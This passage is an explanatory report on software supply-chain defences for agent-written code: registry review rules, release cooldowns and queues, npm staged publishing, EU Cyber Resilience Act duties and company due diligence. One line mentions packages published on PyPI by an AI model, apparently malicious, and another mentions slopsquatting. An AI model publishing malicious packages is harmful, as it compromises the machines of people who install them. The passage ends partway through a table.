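In October 2025, Julia's developers debated review rules for AI-written packages in the thread *Should General have a guideline or rule preventing registration of vibe-coded packages?*. The opening post defined *vibe coding* as building software with a language model without reviewing the code it writes. The guidelines for General, a Julia package registry, now encourage AI-assisted programming under a person's guidance and forbid packages whose authors have no idea what the code does.

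The registry had some reason to act. According to the early 2026 discussion, one user submitted about two dozen vibe-coded packages within an hour. Another submission called functions that did not exist in Luxor, a Julia drawing package, and would have failed when run. When reviewers asked one author how his package related to existing ones, he pasted the question into Claude and sent back several thousand words that didn't answer it. This is why the guidelines also discourage AI-written replies to reviewers.

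Reviewers could spot these cases because the authors had been so careless. When a package is tidy, reviewers have no direct way to tell whether its author understands it. In the 2025 discussion, one developer admitted that he had registered PixelMatch.jl, Claude's translation of a JavaScript library, although he had noticed some pointless and inefficient code. He thought other people might find the package useful because it passed the original library's tests and met a real need. He had read at least some of the code and used the package, and another participant doubted that this counted as vibe coding.

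Goerz, a developer who helps check new registrations, thought formal peer review was "much too high of a bar" and did not want to take on an editor's job. He was more interested in having a program run each new package's tests, and later suggested it also check that they exercise at least half of the code. Such a rule would be easy to enforce and would have stopped the package with the invented Luxor functions if its tests had used them. But an agent can also write the tests, and can write them to pass. One participant said he would be completely sure of satellite software that passed its tests, without reading a line of it, but this assumes that the tests cover everything that could go wrong.

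Others wanted a curated subset of General whose packages could depend only on other curated packages. One of them proposed that the registry stop merging an update automatically if it added a dependency that didn't qualify. This rule would have held up the malicious event-stream release. The registry has not adopted it. In August 2026 a participant in *Revoking packages*, another Julia discussion, noted that a bot adds most registrations, and someone replied that any further curation would probably take the form of stricter automatic checks.

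General's three-day wait gives people a chance to read a new package, and anyone can block it with a comment. If nobody comments, the bot merges it, and nobody can tell from the record whether anyone read the code.

### What a review requirement would have to specify

Julia's rule depends on what an author understood, which a distributor cannot observe. A rule about what a reviewer did would be easier to enforce, but it would have to settle at least four things.

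- *Who reads.* The reviewer should be a person or organisation that the distributor already knows and can contact, which rules out invented reviewers like the one on myNetwork's page. For Pleat, she should also know C well enough to follow a decompression routine.
- *Which change.* She should read every upstream difference between the last reviewed release and the new one, including new dependencies and files that appear only in the release archive. Debian's sponsors already have to understand each change they see, so the main addition would be to stop filtering out the upstream files. Debian's vote on AI did not clearly require this.
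- *How independently.* The reviewer should not have written the change, operated the agent that wrote it or published the release. The publisher should not be able to choose her either, because a patient attacker could pick a friend or a second account.
- *With what record.* She should sign a public statement that gives both versions and their hashes, says what she looked for, and lists anything she could not check, such as a generated file. Debian's dashboard already gives a name, a version and a verdict, and cargo-vet adds the standard that the reviewer applied.

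The rule also needs a consequence. If Debian received Pleat 2.4.1 without a review record, it could keep serving 2.4.0 until somebody read the four lines or the release team granted a public exception. A program can check whether the record exists, whether its hashes match and whether the reviewer is on the approved list, but not how carefully the reviewer read. To find that out, Debian could ask another expert to read a small random sample of approved releases without seeing the first verdict, and publish what the first reviewers missed.

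## Should a new release wait before users can install it?

A reviewer may take days to get to Pleat 2.4.1, and until then a distributor has to serve either the new release or the old one. Most registries serve the new one within minutes. Attackers who steal a maintainer's account count on this speed, because automated tools can install their release on thousands of machines before anyone looks at it.

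Three parties can make a release wait. Users can set a *cooldown*, which makes their tools ignore any release younger than a chosen age. A distributor can run an *upload queue*, which holds every uploaded release for a period before users can install it. Maintainers can use *staged publishing*, npm's optional holding area, where a release stays until one of them approves it.

Debian has delayed packages for decades. A package stays in unstable for at least two to ten days, depending on its declared urgency, before it can move to testing. Nesbitt notes that it also has to build successfully and meet limits on serious bugs. People who run unstable get new packages immediately, so they voluntarily test them for everyone else. Andres Freund was using unstable when he found the xz backdoor. By then the backdoored package had reached testing despite the wait of a few days, but it never reached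 Debian's stable release, which takes new upstream versions only about every two years.

| Delay | Who controls it | Who gets the protection | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooldown | The user or the user's company | Only those who set it | The release reaches the chosen age |
| Upload queue | The distributor | Everyone who installs from that distributor | The set time passes |
| Staged publishing | The maintainers | Everyone who installs the package | A maintainer approves, possibly within seconds |
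| Debian's unstable collection | Debian | Users of testing and stable | The minimum time passes and the package meets the other conditions |

### How much would a week's wait help?

William Woodruff, who helped build PyPI's attestation system, made the best-known case for cooldowns in November 2025. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that Woodruff examined ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025, including those on xz, Ultralytics, and chalk and debug. Most were detected less than a week after they began. Woodruff estimated that waiting a week or two would reduce exposure by 80 to 90 per cent, and called the technique free and easy.

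Nesbitt (2026) reports in *package managers need to cool down* that the count behind this was eight attacks out of ten. That supports 80 per cent for a one-week wait, but reaching 90 per cent would take a longer wait, to stop a ninth attack. Woodruff counted each attack once, however many machines it reached, so the result is a share of attacks, not of infected machines. The sample is also so small that, even if he had picked the attacks at random, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 44 to 97 per cent.

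He picked attacks that people had already found, which probably makes cooldowns look better than they are. His list can't include attacks that nobody has noticed, and those are the most likely to go undetected for more than a week. The benefit also depends on how often someone updates. A developer who updates once a month already waits about two weeks on average and gains much less than one whose tools update every night. The blog post *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) concedes only that cooldowns are easy, and expresses doubt that they solve the problem of malicious dependencies.

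Several attacks in 2026 still fit Woodruff's pattern. *Dependency cooldowns*, a post on Christian Schneider's site, reports that registries removed the malicious versions of axios and of LiteLLM, a Python package for calling AI models, within hours. It also describes an attack that a cooldown would have missed because the attacker didn't need to publish a new version. The attacker moved existing version tags of trivy-action, a security scanner that many projects run in their build workflows, so that they pointed to malicious code.

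In July 2026, PyPI began refusing new files for any release more than 14 days old, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026). The rule prevents someone with a stolen token from adding a malicious file to an old release that users already trust. PyPI knew of no confirmed attack of this kind.

Tools added cooldowns more often than any other feature over sixteen weeks in mid-2026, according to *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026). Projects were slower to turn them on. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates. Only 135 had set a cooldown between July 2025 and April 2026, most commonly of seven days. Of the 75 that did so purely for security,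 43 were responding to a warning from an automatic checker.

Developers who act mainly when a program prompts them will probably keep the default. In July 2026, GitHub gave Dependabot a default wait of three days, which users can change or turn off (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

### Does a cooldown depend on other people getting hacked?

Cal Paterson thinks a new release should wait before users can install it, but he objects to cooldowns, which each project sets to delay its own installs. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (2026), he argues that cooldowns work because people without one install the malware first, are harmed by it and warn everyone else. He accepts that a cooldown gives a modest benefit to the person who uses it, but not that a whole ecosystem should rely on cooldowns. Every package manager also has to add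 the feature, and every project has to configure it. Even then, a developer can bypass the setting by running one install command outside the project's folder.

Paterson instead proposes separating *publication*, when a maintainer sends a release to the registry, from *distribution*, when the registry starts serving it. In between, the registry could run its checks, let outside scanners examine the file, show the public what had changed and offer the release to volunteer testers. It could also notify all the project's maintainers. If someone had stolen Pleat's publishing token, the maintainer would get an email saying that version 2.4.1 had entered the queue and would have a few days to stop it.

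Woodruff replied that people who use cooldowns are free-riding on security companies, not on other developers. These companies scan new releases because finding malware first brings them business. He had already argued that cooldowns would still work if everyone used them, because the companies would keep scanning and some people would always want the newest version. He agreed that upload queues would be better, but thought it would be hard to take instant distribution away from people who are used to it.

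Past cases partly support both views. Security vendors owned all 15 systems known to have run the package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI. But a user reported event-stream's strange dependency, and Freund found the xz backdoor while using the software. Woodruff's answer seems right for crude malware that scanners recognise, but Paterson's worry is more serious for subtler malware.

*Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* proposes releasing each update to users in stages. This would share the risk more fairly than leaving it with whoever forgot to set a cooldown. One commenter objected that scanners don't need users to install a release first, so a registry could show it only to scanners and make it public after they cleared it.

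npm's malware scan already works a little like this, but it usually takes only minutes. A queue of several days for every update would cause more trouble. In a comment on Brockmeier's article, taladar describes adding a feature to his own library and wanting to use it immediately in another project. If he had a chain of four packages, each needing the new version of the one before, a seven-day queue could take four weeks to release them all. Another reader, mathstuf, suggests serving a queued version to anyone who asks for it by its exact number. That would help taladar, while automatic updates would still wait.

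### How staged publishing works on npm

npm made staged publishing generally available in May 2026. If Pleat's maintainer uses it with her GitHub workflow, a release goes through these steps:

1. The workflow builds the package and runs `npm stage publish`. This needs no second login factor, so it can run without her.
2. npm puts the finished file in a queue and reserves the version number. Users can't install it yet.
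3. npm checks the file automatically. Any maintainer can download it and look inside.
4. A maintainer with permission to publish approves or rejects it, using a second factor. The workflow's own short-lived credentials can't do this.
5. If she approves, npm makes the release public. There is no minimum wait.

At first, maintainers could stage releases only for packages already on npm. According to npm's *staged publishing*, they can now stage a new package too, and npm publishes an empty placeholder until they approve the package.

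Staging protects Pleat only if its maintainer also blocks direct publishing. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends limiting the registered workflow to staging, so that npm rejects any attempt to publish directly. npm warns that adding staging does not make an account more secure, and advises maintainers to delete tokens that can bypass two-factor authentication.

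GitHub plans to remove most of those tokens' powers. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), they were to lose the ability to change accounts and package permissions in August 2026 and to publish directly around January 2027. After that, they will only be able to read private packages and stage releases. In September, GitHub introduced tokens that can stage but not publish, for projects that can't yet move to trusted publishing. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) still gives January as the target, and warns that the new tokens can move the labels that set which version npm installs by default. A thief could therefore use one to send Pleat's users back to an old version with a known flaw.

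The security researcher Adnan Khan, quoted in InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available*, urged everyone who publishes on npm to turn staging on. He pointed to Shai-Hulud, malware that spread from package to package using stolen credentials. Staging could also have stopped the TanStack attack, since the hijacked workflow could have added releases to the staging queue but not published them from it. Others in the article doubted that enough maintainers would use an optional feature.

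An approval shows only that somebody with a maintainer's account and second factor agreed to release a particular file, not that they opened it or that anyone outside the project saw it. Jia Tan could have approved the backdoored xz releases, and an attacker who tricked a maintainer into giving up their password and second factor could also approve a malicious release.

npm is also introducing batches, in which one second-factor check can approve up to 100 versions, with one version per package. Projects that publish dozens of packages together need something like this. But TanStack's 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages, would have fitted into two batches, so a maintainer who expected a large release might have approved them all with two taps on a security key.

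### Malware that spreads, fixes that wait

A wait delays good releases as well as bad ones. Suppose a hosting company has 1,000 servers that use Pleat. Once a release is old enough to install, 100 servers install it each day for ten days. An attacker publishes a malicious version, and npm removes it after exactly two days. Later, Pleat's maintainer publishes an urgent security fix, and attackers break into 0.2 per cent of the unpatched servers each day.

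| Wait | Servers that install the malicious release | Servers that attackers break into before the fix arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | About 10 |
| One day | 100 | About 12 |
| Seven days | 0 | About 24 |

With no wait, a server goes an average of five days without the fix, so attackers break into about 1,000 × 5 × 0.002 = 10 servers. Each day of waiting adds another 1,000 × 0.002 = 2 servers.

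Compared with no wait, a seven-day wait saves 200 servers from each malicious release and loses 14 for each urgent fix it delays. It is worthwhile unless Pleat has more than about 14 urgent fixes for every malicious release. If attackers worked ten times as fast, two urgent fixes per malicious release would cancel the benefit. If npm removed the malware within a day, a one-day wait would save every server and lose only two for each urgent fix, and waiting another six days would only add risk.

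The zero in the last row depends on somebody finding the malware while these servers wait. Paterson worries about the case where everyone waits seven days and only victims notice malware. npm would then remove the release on the ninth day, by which time 200 servers would have installed it.

Readers of Brockmeier's article disagreed about how urgent most fixes are. One, roc, argued that language models can now quickly work out which flaw a patch repairs and write an attack for it, so users of browsers or web frameworks need the fix immediately. Another, farnz, replied that many attackers can't profitably probe every site on the first day, so a week's delay may be acceptable for people who aren't valuable targets. Both could be right about different software. A distributor that set one delay for everything would make it too long for some users or too short for others.

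### Who may approve an exception?

If the hosting company could install urgent fixes immediately and wait seven days to install everything else, it would lose no servers to the malicious release and about 10 to the flaw. This works only if an attacker can't get a malicious release treated as urgent.

As the publisher, Pleat's maintainer knows best whether a fix is urgent, but anyone who steals her account can mark malware as urgent too. Debian lets packagers declare an upload's urgency, which is less risky because Debian knows who they are. An open registry can't rely on knowing who its publishers are.

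*Whoever issues a security advisory.* GitHub exempts security updates from Dependabot's default wait. Nesbitt notes that Renovate, a similar tool, and Hex, the package manager for Elixir and Erlang, can also lift the wait when an advisory appears. mathstuf points out that an advisory draws attention most attackers would rather avoid. However, an advisory establishes that the old version has a flaw without showing that the new one is safe. In a Hacker News discussion of Paterson's post (2026), the commenter bnjemian suggests that an attacker could help write an urgent patch and slip a second vulnerability into it. bnjemian also notes that without exceptions, a patch waiting in a public queue would show attackers the flaw before anyone could install the patch.

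A user who has set a cooldown can override it for a single version. Rust's package manager, Cargo, has a setting for this, and the version then stays in the project's lockfile. The decision affects only that user, but few users know enough about a transitive dependency to make it well.

Debian's security team can speed up security fixes. Paterson suggests that registries sell faster reviews to companies, still run the automatic checks in full, and use the money to fund security work for everyone. Nesbitt would also prefer a funded, shared review service to having each project invent its own exceptions.

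For critical packages, the distributor's team seems the best choice to grant exceptions to the wait, since it can require a review by someone who neither wrote nor published the fix. Urgent fixes are often short, and an on-call reviewer might read Pleat's four lines within an hour. The exception should cover only the version she read, and she should publish her reason. If the registry sold faster reviews, it would have a motive to approve the fixes, so whoever pays should not choose the reviewer.

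### The Nx contributor whose cooldown did nothing

Nx makes tools for managing large software projects. On 11 May 2026 one of its contributors ran pnpm, the alternative npm installer, in another organisation's repository. The repository had a seven-day cooldown, but pnpm still installed a malicious TanStack package that was 77 minutes old.

Hsu (2026) explains in *Postmortem* that the cooldown did not take effect because the repository specified pnpm 10.14, and the setting worked only from version 10.16. The older version did not recognise the setting and skipped it without a warning. The malware stole the contributor's GitHub token and was using it within 74 seconds.

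A week later an attacker used the contributor's identity to publish a malicious version of Nx Console, an add-on for the code editor VS Code. It passed automatic checks at both marketplaces that carried it. Microsoft's marketplace emails publishers after every upload, and a maintainer who wasn't expecting a release saw the email and removed the add-on 11 minutes later. The other marketplace, Open VSX, sends no such email, and the malicious version stayed up there for 36 minutes.

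The marketplaces recorded 28 installations and 41 downloads, but Nx's own data showed about 6,000 activations. These figures measure different things, and Nx had not reconciled them when Hsu wrote. Publishing Nx Console now requires approval from someone other than the person who starts the release.

Both parts of this case support Paterson's argument. A one-day upload queue at npm would have protected the contributor with any version of pnpm, because TanStack's malware was publicly known within about five hours. The email that exposed the fake Nx Console release was almost exactly the notification he proposed, but it arrived after users could already install the add-on.

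Other cooldowns can also fail without raising an error. Tanaka and colleagues found a repository that had written `default` instead of `default-days`, so its four-day cooldown delayed nothing. According to Shibata's *Cool down before you install* (2026), Ruby's installer, Bundler, lets through any version without a recorded publication time. *Dependency cooldowns in rust* (2026) shows that versions of Cargo before 1.100 print a warning and install the package anyway. npm 12 and pnpm 12 now stop with an error if they find a setting they don't recognise, which would have prevented the Nx failure.

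A company can enforce the cooldown on a *proxy*, a server through which all its downloads pass, instead of relying on each developer's settings. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a proxy that imposes a seven-day wait on npm and PyPI packages. It blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days, and those Jurković checked were all normal releases. Most releases a cooldown blocks will be harmless, so its users have to accept many small delays for occasional protection.

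### Waiting for somebody to read the code

Neither a rebuild nor a malware scan would catch the agent-written Pleat fix that drops a length check. The maintainer would approve the release because she had already merged the change. If nobody reads the code during a seven-day wait, users get the same flaw a week later. The first backdoored xz release was public for about five weeks before Freund reported it, and event-stream's malicious dependency went unnoticed for about two and a half months. An attacker who expects a seven-day wait can also write code that does nothing for the first month.

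The wait is much more useful if a reviewer starts reading when the release arrives. If she notices a missing check on the second day, Debian or npm can refuse the release before anyone has installed it, and nobody has to track down affected machines. For a critical package, a distributor could end the wait once it receives a signed review of that version, rather than after seven days. A four-line change might go out the same afternoon, while a 2,000-line change from an agent would wait until somebody had read it.

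## What can be required of companies that build on these components?

Somebody has to pay the expert who reads Pleat's code. The maintainer earns nothing from the library, and most of npm's users pay npm nothing. The company that sells the backup service uses Pleat to serve paying customers.

This is the main argument for putting duties on integrators. Integrators also have choices that maintainers lack. The backup company can replace its upload toolkit, stay on an old version of Pleat or hire someone to examine the new version. Pleat's maintainer cannot choose who uses her work.

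The main argument against requiring each company to examine the components it uses is waste, since thousands of companies could examine the same code. Many would do it badly, because few of their developers know C well enough to judge a decompression routine. A company that finds a flaw also protects only its own customers unless it tells somebody else. A sensible rule would therefore let companies share the work and make them pass on what they find. The European Union's new law does a little to let companies share the work, but more to make them report flaws.

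### Due diligence under EU law

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Most duties fall on the *manufacturer*, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The backup company is a manufacturer even if other people wrote most of the code in its program. The Act also covers software the company developed for its own servers if the program can't work without it. It doesn't normally cover a service that customers only use remotely, with nothing to install, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of guidance that the European Commission published in July 2026.

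A manufacturer must exercise *due diligence* over components from other people, so that they don't compromise the security of the product. This includes open-source components that nobody sells. The Act's introductory text suggests four ways to do it:

- check whether the component has the CE marking, which indicates that its manufacturer has declared it compliant with EU rules;
- check whether it gets regular security updates;
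- look it up in public databases of known vulnerabilities;
- carry out additional security tests.

A manufacturer should use one or more of these, depending on how risky the component is. Only the last could find a flaw that nobody has reported yet.

Orrick explains that the company doesn't have to bring each open-source component into compliance individually, but its product as a whole has to comply. So the backup company doesn't have to certify Pleat, but it can't excuse a hole in its program because the hole is in Pleat.

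The company must also deal with vulnerabilities after the sale, including those in components, for at least five years or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. When it finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the maintainer, fix the flaw in its own product, and share the code for any fix it has written. One careful company could therefore protect everyone who uses Pleat, if the maintainer accepts and releases the fix.

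This duty could also create a lot of work upstream. If 200 companies run the same scanner and find the same flaw, Pleat's maintainer could receive 200 reports with 200 slightly different patches. Companies will probably use AI agents to write many of them.

### Volunteers, foundations and shared assessments

Pleat's maintainer gives the library away, so the Act places no duties on her. Regular releases don't make a project commercial, and neither does financial support from companies that use it. She can accept donations and stay exempt if she doesn't intend to make a profit. People who contribute code to a project they aren't responsible for are also exempt.

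She would become a manufacturer if she charged for Pleat. It is less clear whether selling support would also make her one. Under the Act's introductory text, charging more than cost for support is a possible sign of commercial activity. But Orrick reports that under the guidance, merely offering support for separate purchase does not put the software on the market. The guidance is not binding, so a court could disagree.

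A foundation or company that gives an open-source project sustained support may be an *open-source software steward*, but only if the project is intended for commercial use and the organization plays a main part in keeping it viable. Stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain attacks. They don't have to review contributions or approve releases, and the authorities can't fine them.

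The Commission may also create voluntary *security attestation* programmes. Unlike the signed build records that npm and PyPI use, these would involve assessing whether an open-source component meets some or all of the Act's requirements. Developers, users or public bodies could start the assessment or pay for it. The companies that use Pleat could then share the cost of one good assessment. Its value would depend on how quickly the assessors could update it, since the next release may contain different code.

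National authorities can also ask the manufacturers of certain kinds of product for their *software bills of materials* (SBOMs), which list the components in each product. They can then combine the answers, without naming companies, to see which components the EU depends on. This survey could help with choosing what to assess. Because it would cover companies' private code, it could find critical components that other lists leave out. But the Act doesn't require anyone to act on the results, so nobody would have to review Pleat even if it came first.

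### Resellers, registries and companies that sell Linux

In the Act, a "distributor" is a business that passes on a finished product without changing it, such as a shop that resells the backup program. The shop must check that the product has the CE marking and the right documents, but it doesn't have to inspect the code. If the shop has reason to believe that the product breaks the security requirements, it must stop selling the product.

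Registries mostly have even fewer duties. The European Union does not treat hosting software on an open repository or package manager as supplying it on the market. A registry legally counts as a distributor only if it supplies the software commercially. npm can therefore serve Pleat to every company in the EU with no duty to check it for them.

A company that sells a Linux distribution probably counts as a manufacturer, because it compiles other people's software, often patches it, and markets the collection under its own name. A reseller also becomes a manufacturer if it puts its own name on a product or substantially changes it. As a manufacturer, the distribution company would owe due diligence on every component in its product, including Pleat. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring the people who pass components on to check them.

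That duty depends on whether the collection is supplied commercially, not on how many people use it. Debian gives its collection away, so it probably has no such duty, even for the same version of Pleat. Orrick reports that a company that sells one edition and gives away a nearly identical one has a manufacturer's duties for the first and a steward's duties for the second.

### What applies now

| Date | What starts to apply |
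|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for appointing the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | The new EU rules on product liability, for products put on the market after that date |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act, including due diligence and reporting flaws upstream |

In December 2026, therefore, the Act requires companies to report attacks but does not yet require them to examine their components. The reporting duty also covers products that were on sale before December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

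A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. Severe incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the second notice. An incident is severe if, among other things, it could put malicious code into the product. The backup company would almost certainly have to report shipping a hijacked release of Pleat.

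The reports go to a national security response team and to ENISA, through a shared platform that opened on 11 September. The platform does not record when a company learned of an exploited vulnerability, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) points out. The deadlines run from that moment, so a company needs its own evidence of it. The same independent guide notes that, as of late July, the EU had not formally cited any technical standard that companies could follow to be presumed compliant. Companies preparing for 2027 therefore have to judge for themselves how much testing is enough.

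The dates have not changed so far, and the July guidance left them all in place. The full title of the Commission's Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 proposal to simplify digital law, does not list the Act among the laws to be amended (European Commission, *Commission Staff Working Document*, 2025). The EU's legal database marks the Act as changed, but the current version has the same date as the original, which suggests corrections to the wording rather than a later amendment.

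### Paying for the damage

The Cyber Resilience Act sets out what companies must do in advance. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, determines who pays when a defective product hurts someone. According to the introduction to the Act, manufacturers are liable even if they were not at fault, and failing to provide security updates can be enough to make them liable.

The Directive treats software as a product, whether someone sells it alone or builds it into something else. It exempts open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, an injured person can claim against the company but not against the volunteer who wrote it.

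Suppose a flaw in Pleat destroys a family's photographs in the backup program. The family could claim compensation from the backup company, but not from Pleat's maintainer. The company couldn't avoid liability just by showing that it had checked Pleat carefully. Its records would still matter, though, because a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.

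This gives companies a reason to look for checks that prevent damage, not just checks that are easy to document. However, only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive, for injury, property damage or the loss of data they don't use professionally. A business that loses its customer database or has its passwords stolen has to rely on its contract or other national law. Attacks on software components often target such data, so the Directive leaves out much of the harm they cause.

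### The United States steps back

The US government has used its power as a customer. After Executive Order 14028, the White House budget office required federal agencies to obtain another kind of attestation before using certain outside software, a signed form in which the producer vouched for its own development practices. The producer had to state, among other things, that it made a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy and that it checked for vulnerabilities. The form covered the producer's own product, and agencies did not have to collect one from each component's author.

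A signed form is weak evidence about any particular release. The backup company could truthfully describe its procedures and still ship the faulty version of Pleat. The form was useful mainly because a senior person had to sign the description.

The budget office ended the requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the old rules "unproven and burdensome" and argued that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency must still keep an inventory of its software and hardware and decide what assurance it needs. Agencies may keep using the form and may write contracts that let them ask for an SBOM. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the government's general purchasing rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

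Vought's objection to one form for everybody has some merit, since a payroll system and a weather display don't need the same scrutiny. But a supplier may now face different questions from each agency, and an agency with few security staff may not ask any. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) also describes the change as a move from a single approach to requirements that each agency tailors.

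### Rules that ignore who wrote the code

None of these rules treats AI-written code differently. The Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers the same duties whether a person or an AI agent wrote a component. Its provisions on AI concern only products that are themselves high-risk AI systems. Vought's memorandum doesn't mention AI. The Product Liability Directive covers AI systems as software, but liability for a faulty component does not depend on whether an AI model wrote it.

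Integrators' duties should probably apply to all components, since integrators can't reliably tell who wrote a given one. A company then also can't excuse a bad component by saying that an agent wrote it.

The suggested checks are weak because an agent can produce frequent updates and a new flaw won't be in any database. A project with a busy agent may even look better maintained than one with a careful human author.

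ENISA's *Technical Advisory for Secure Use of Package Managers* (2026) gives non-binding advice on AI, but it covers AI tools that choose packages rather than write them. A developer who lets an AI model write an application may also let it choose the packages, and may then not know why a package is there. Models sometimes invent package names, and attackers can register those names and wait for someone to install them, which is known as *slopsquatting*. ENISA suggests that companies keep track of every package an AI tool adds, ask whether the application needs it, and automate the checks. A company would then know which packages its own AI tools had installed, but not whether an AI tool had written them.

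### What careful companies already do

ENISA advises developers to ask whether they need a package at all before they install it. It recommends checking the package's maintenance and popularity but warns that people can inflate popularity figures. It also gives examples of packages that remain in use long after development stopped. People still download node-serialize every week, although its last version is 11 years old and a database search would show that the package has a known critical vulnerability. crypto-js still gets millions of downloads a week although its developers have discontinued it, and a database search would miss it because it has no known vulnerability.

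Once a company has chosen its packages, it can use several controls, each of which has a cost.

| Control | What it helps to prevent | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pin exact versions in a lockfile | A new release entering the product unnoticed | Known flaws remain until somebody updates |
| Install through an internal registry or proxy | Packages from unapproved places, and failed builds when a public registry is down | Somebody has to run it and decide what to allow |
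| Compare each file's hash with an approved one | A file that changed after approval | A bad file passes if somebody approved it |
| Block installation scripts | Malicious code that runs during installation | Some packages stop working |
| Scan the SBOM for known vulnerabilities | Shipping a component with a published flaw | Misses new flaws and flags code that the product never runs |

An internal registry also guards against *dependency confusion*. Suppose the backup company has a private package called backup-tools, at version 1.2, and an attacker publishes a public package with the same name at version 99. A package manager that searches both the internal and public registries may pick the higher version and install the attacker's code. The company can prevent this by allowing installations only from its own registry and making sure that registry doesn't fetch the public copy.

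Companies also have to decide which warnings to deal with first. ENISA gives the example of treating a flaw as urgent if its severity score is at least 7 out of 10, or if the estimated probability that attackers will exploit it is at least 30 per cent. A developer can then check whether the product ever runs the faulty code. This can avoid many unnecessary updates, but ENISA cautions that an attacker may find an unexpected way to reach code that seemed unused.

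Few companies will set up all these controls by hand, so the default settings of common tools matter. In March 2026, ENISA thought that blocking installation scripts might suit high-security environments best, because it could break packages. A few months later, npm 12 began blocking these scripts by default for everyone, and GitHub explains that they now run only if the developer allows them. npm 12 also blocks dependencies fetched directly from a Git repository or a web address unless the developer permits them. Developers can review the blocked scripts and save a list of approved ones with the project, where colleagues can see it.

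This default would have blocked the usual route in the attack on ua-parser-js, a popular npm package. The attackers took over the maintainer's account and put malicious code in the installation scripts, which ran when someone installed the package. The default would not have stopped the event-stream attack, whose code became active when developers built the Copay wallet. It would also do nothing about Pleat's missing length check, which matters only when the program opens an archive.

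### Paying somebody else to prepare the components

A company can also buy its open-source components from specialist suppliers such as Chainguard and ActiveState, which rebuild packages from their public source code and offer them in a catalogue. The company's developers install from that catalogue instead of npm or PyPI, and the supplier prepares new versions as upstream projects release them.

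A supplier that builds packages from the source repository can protect customers from an attacker who steals a publishing token and uploads a malicious file to npm, because the supplier never uses that file. Rebuilding doesn't help if the malicious code is in the repository itself, so a buyer should also ask which packages the supplier reviews, and how.

ActiveState's chief executive, Abby Kearns, argues in OpenSSF's *Securing the Source* (2026) that controlling components when they are built works better than scanning the finished product. She has a commercial interest in this view, but it fits the case of a stolen token, where a scanner may miss new malware.

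Paid catalogues also partly solve the problem of repeated work. If a review of one Pleat release costs €1,600 and 200 customers share it, each pays €8. The supplier can afford a C expert whom none of the customers could keep busy. However, companies that don't pay get no protection, and the supplier has little reason to share its results with competitors. The supplier also becomes a very attractive target for attackers, since its customers all trust it.

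### Due diligence on Pleat

Suppose the backup company is preparing for December 2027. It uses the faulty version of Pleat 2.4.1, in which the agent's fix dropped the length check. The table shows what the company's file on Pleat might contain, with invented findings and times.

| Step | What the company records | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the risk | High: Pleat is written in C and opens files that may come from strangers | 1 hour |
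| Look for the CE marking | None, because nobody sells Pleat | 15 minutes |
| Check the update history | Regular releases, and past security flaws fixed within two weeks | 30 minutes |
| Search vulnerability databases | No known flaw in version 2.4.1 | 15 minutes |
| Rebuild from source | The result matches the published package | 2 hours |
| Run security tests | Some damaged archives make Pleat write outside its allotted memory | 8 hours |

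Pleat has no CE marking, but a volunteer project doesn't need one. After the first four steps, which took two hours, Pleat looks like a sound choice. The rebuild is also reassuring. The flaw shows up only in the last step, *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of damaged files to see whether any makes it malfunction.

The company can't simply return to version 2.4.0, which has the original crash, so it restores the length check in its own copy, runs the tests again and ships the corrected version. It then reports the flaw to Pleat's maintainer and sends her the patch, as the Act will require. If she releases it as 2.4.2, the company can drop its private copy, and npm's and Debian's users can get the fix too. If the company learned that attackers were using the flaw against its product, it would also have to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours.

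The file should record the exact version and hash, the name of whoever did each check, the date, and the reason for the final decision. It should also list what would prompt a new review, such as a new release or a new maintainer. The company has to keep its technical documentation for at least ten years.

Checking Pleat took 12 hours. If the product has 300 components, checking them all the same way would take 3,600 hours, or about two years of one person's work, and much of that work would be out of date by the end. The company could instead do the first four steps for every component and the last two for only the 20 riskiest, which would take 800 hours. It would then find Pleat's flaw only if somebody had ranked Pleat among those 20.

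The authorities can ask to see the file, but the company doesn't have to publish it. The next company that uses Pleat may therefore spend another 12 hours reviewing the same version, unless the first one shares its review in a form that others can check and reuse, as users of cargo-vet do.

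## Can these checks keep pace with agent-written code?

The backup company needed 12 hours to check one version of Pleat. If AI agents help upstream projects release three times as often, a distributor can easily rent more computers to verify signatures, but it will have more trouble hiring people who can read a decompression routine.

### What one more release costs

The table sorts the checks by what they need each time another release arrives.

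| Check | Computer time | People's time |
|---|---|---|
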